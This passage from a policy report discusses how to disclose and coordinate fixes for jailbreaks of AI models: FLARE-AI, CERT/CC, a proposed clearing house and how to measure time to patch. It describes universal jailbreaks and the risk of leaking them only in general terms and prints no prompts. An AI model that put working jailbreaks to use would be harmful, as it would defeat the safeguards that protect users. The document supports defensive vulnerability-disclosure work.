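An outside finder can't use the Forum's channel directly and may have to fill in a separate form for each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on July 1, 2026. The finder answers between six and 30 questions, depending on the problem. The tool then produces a standard report and suggests which developers, coordinators and public incident databases should receive it.

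FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. At launch, it could send reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept them, and otherwise produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. It connects to CERT/CC's case-management system, where staff review each report and contact the affected companies if they think it warrants action. FLARE-AI could therefore make it easier to start the process that CERT/CC used for the two jailbreaks in 2025.

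Sending one report to many recipients is convenient, but if it contains a working universal jailbreak, each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. The prompt should not appear in a public incident database before companies have fixed the problem. It is safer for the finder to send most recipients a description of the jailbreak's effects and give the prompt only to the companies that have to reproduce it.

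Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house take over more of the work. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and would grade each jailbreak against a common standard. It would then tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, finders could publish their work with credit and collect a reward funded by the companies. The clearing house would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

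0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, asks finders to send a general summary and a list of affected models before any details, and promises to say within three business days whether the problem is in scope. Finders can therefore learn whether 0DIN is interested before they hand over the technique. But an outside programme can't make a company reply or fix anything.

A clearing house funded by the companies would have the same weakness unless governments or large customers insisted that companies take part. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Deleting full prompts after a set time would reduce that risk, but staff need some of them to check whether a fix has worked.

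Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, made a more general case against new institutions in evidence to Congress in June 2026, before this proposal appeared. He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new organisations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This is persuasive for sharing among companies that already trust each other, but less persuasive for an outside researcher with no contacts or a company that belongs to none of the existing groups.

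The US government is setting up a similarly named "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" under a June 2026 executive order, but its purpose is to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says the Treasury runs it with two security agencies, and lists coordinating scans and distributing patches among its tasks. That description doesn't cover jailbreaks, though Carnegie Mellon suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of the same reporting chain.

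### Whether sharing shortens time to patch

No published measurement shows that companies fix jailbreaks faster when they share them. The Forum reports improvements without figures, CERT/CC recorded when it told companies but not when they fixed the problem, and FLARE-AI is too new to have produced a measurement.

Sharing probably helps a company that hadn't heard of the jailbreak. If company A learns of a jailbreak on day 1 and tells company B on day 3, B saves the time it would have needed to discover it. Sharing examples could also save B some of the work of building a family-level patch. The MATS case suggests a limit, though. Several companies received much the same information, and some still released vulnerable models, so slow discovery was no longer the problem for them.

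A coordinator could measure how much time an early warning saves without publishing the jailbreaks. It would record when each company received the prompts and rerun them on every model each week until they stopped working. It could tell all the affected companies at once and compare the results with those for jailbreaks that finders had reported to only one company. Telling half of the companies immediately and the rest a month later could give a fairly precise estimate, but it would be hard to justify delaying a warning about a dangerous jailbreak for the sake of an experiment.
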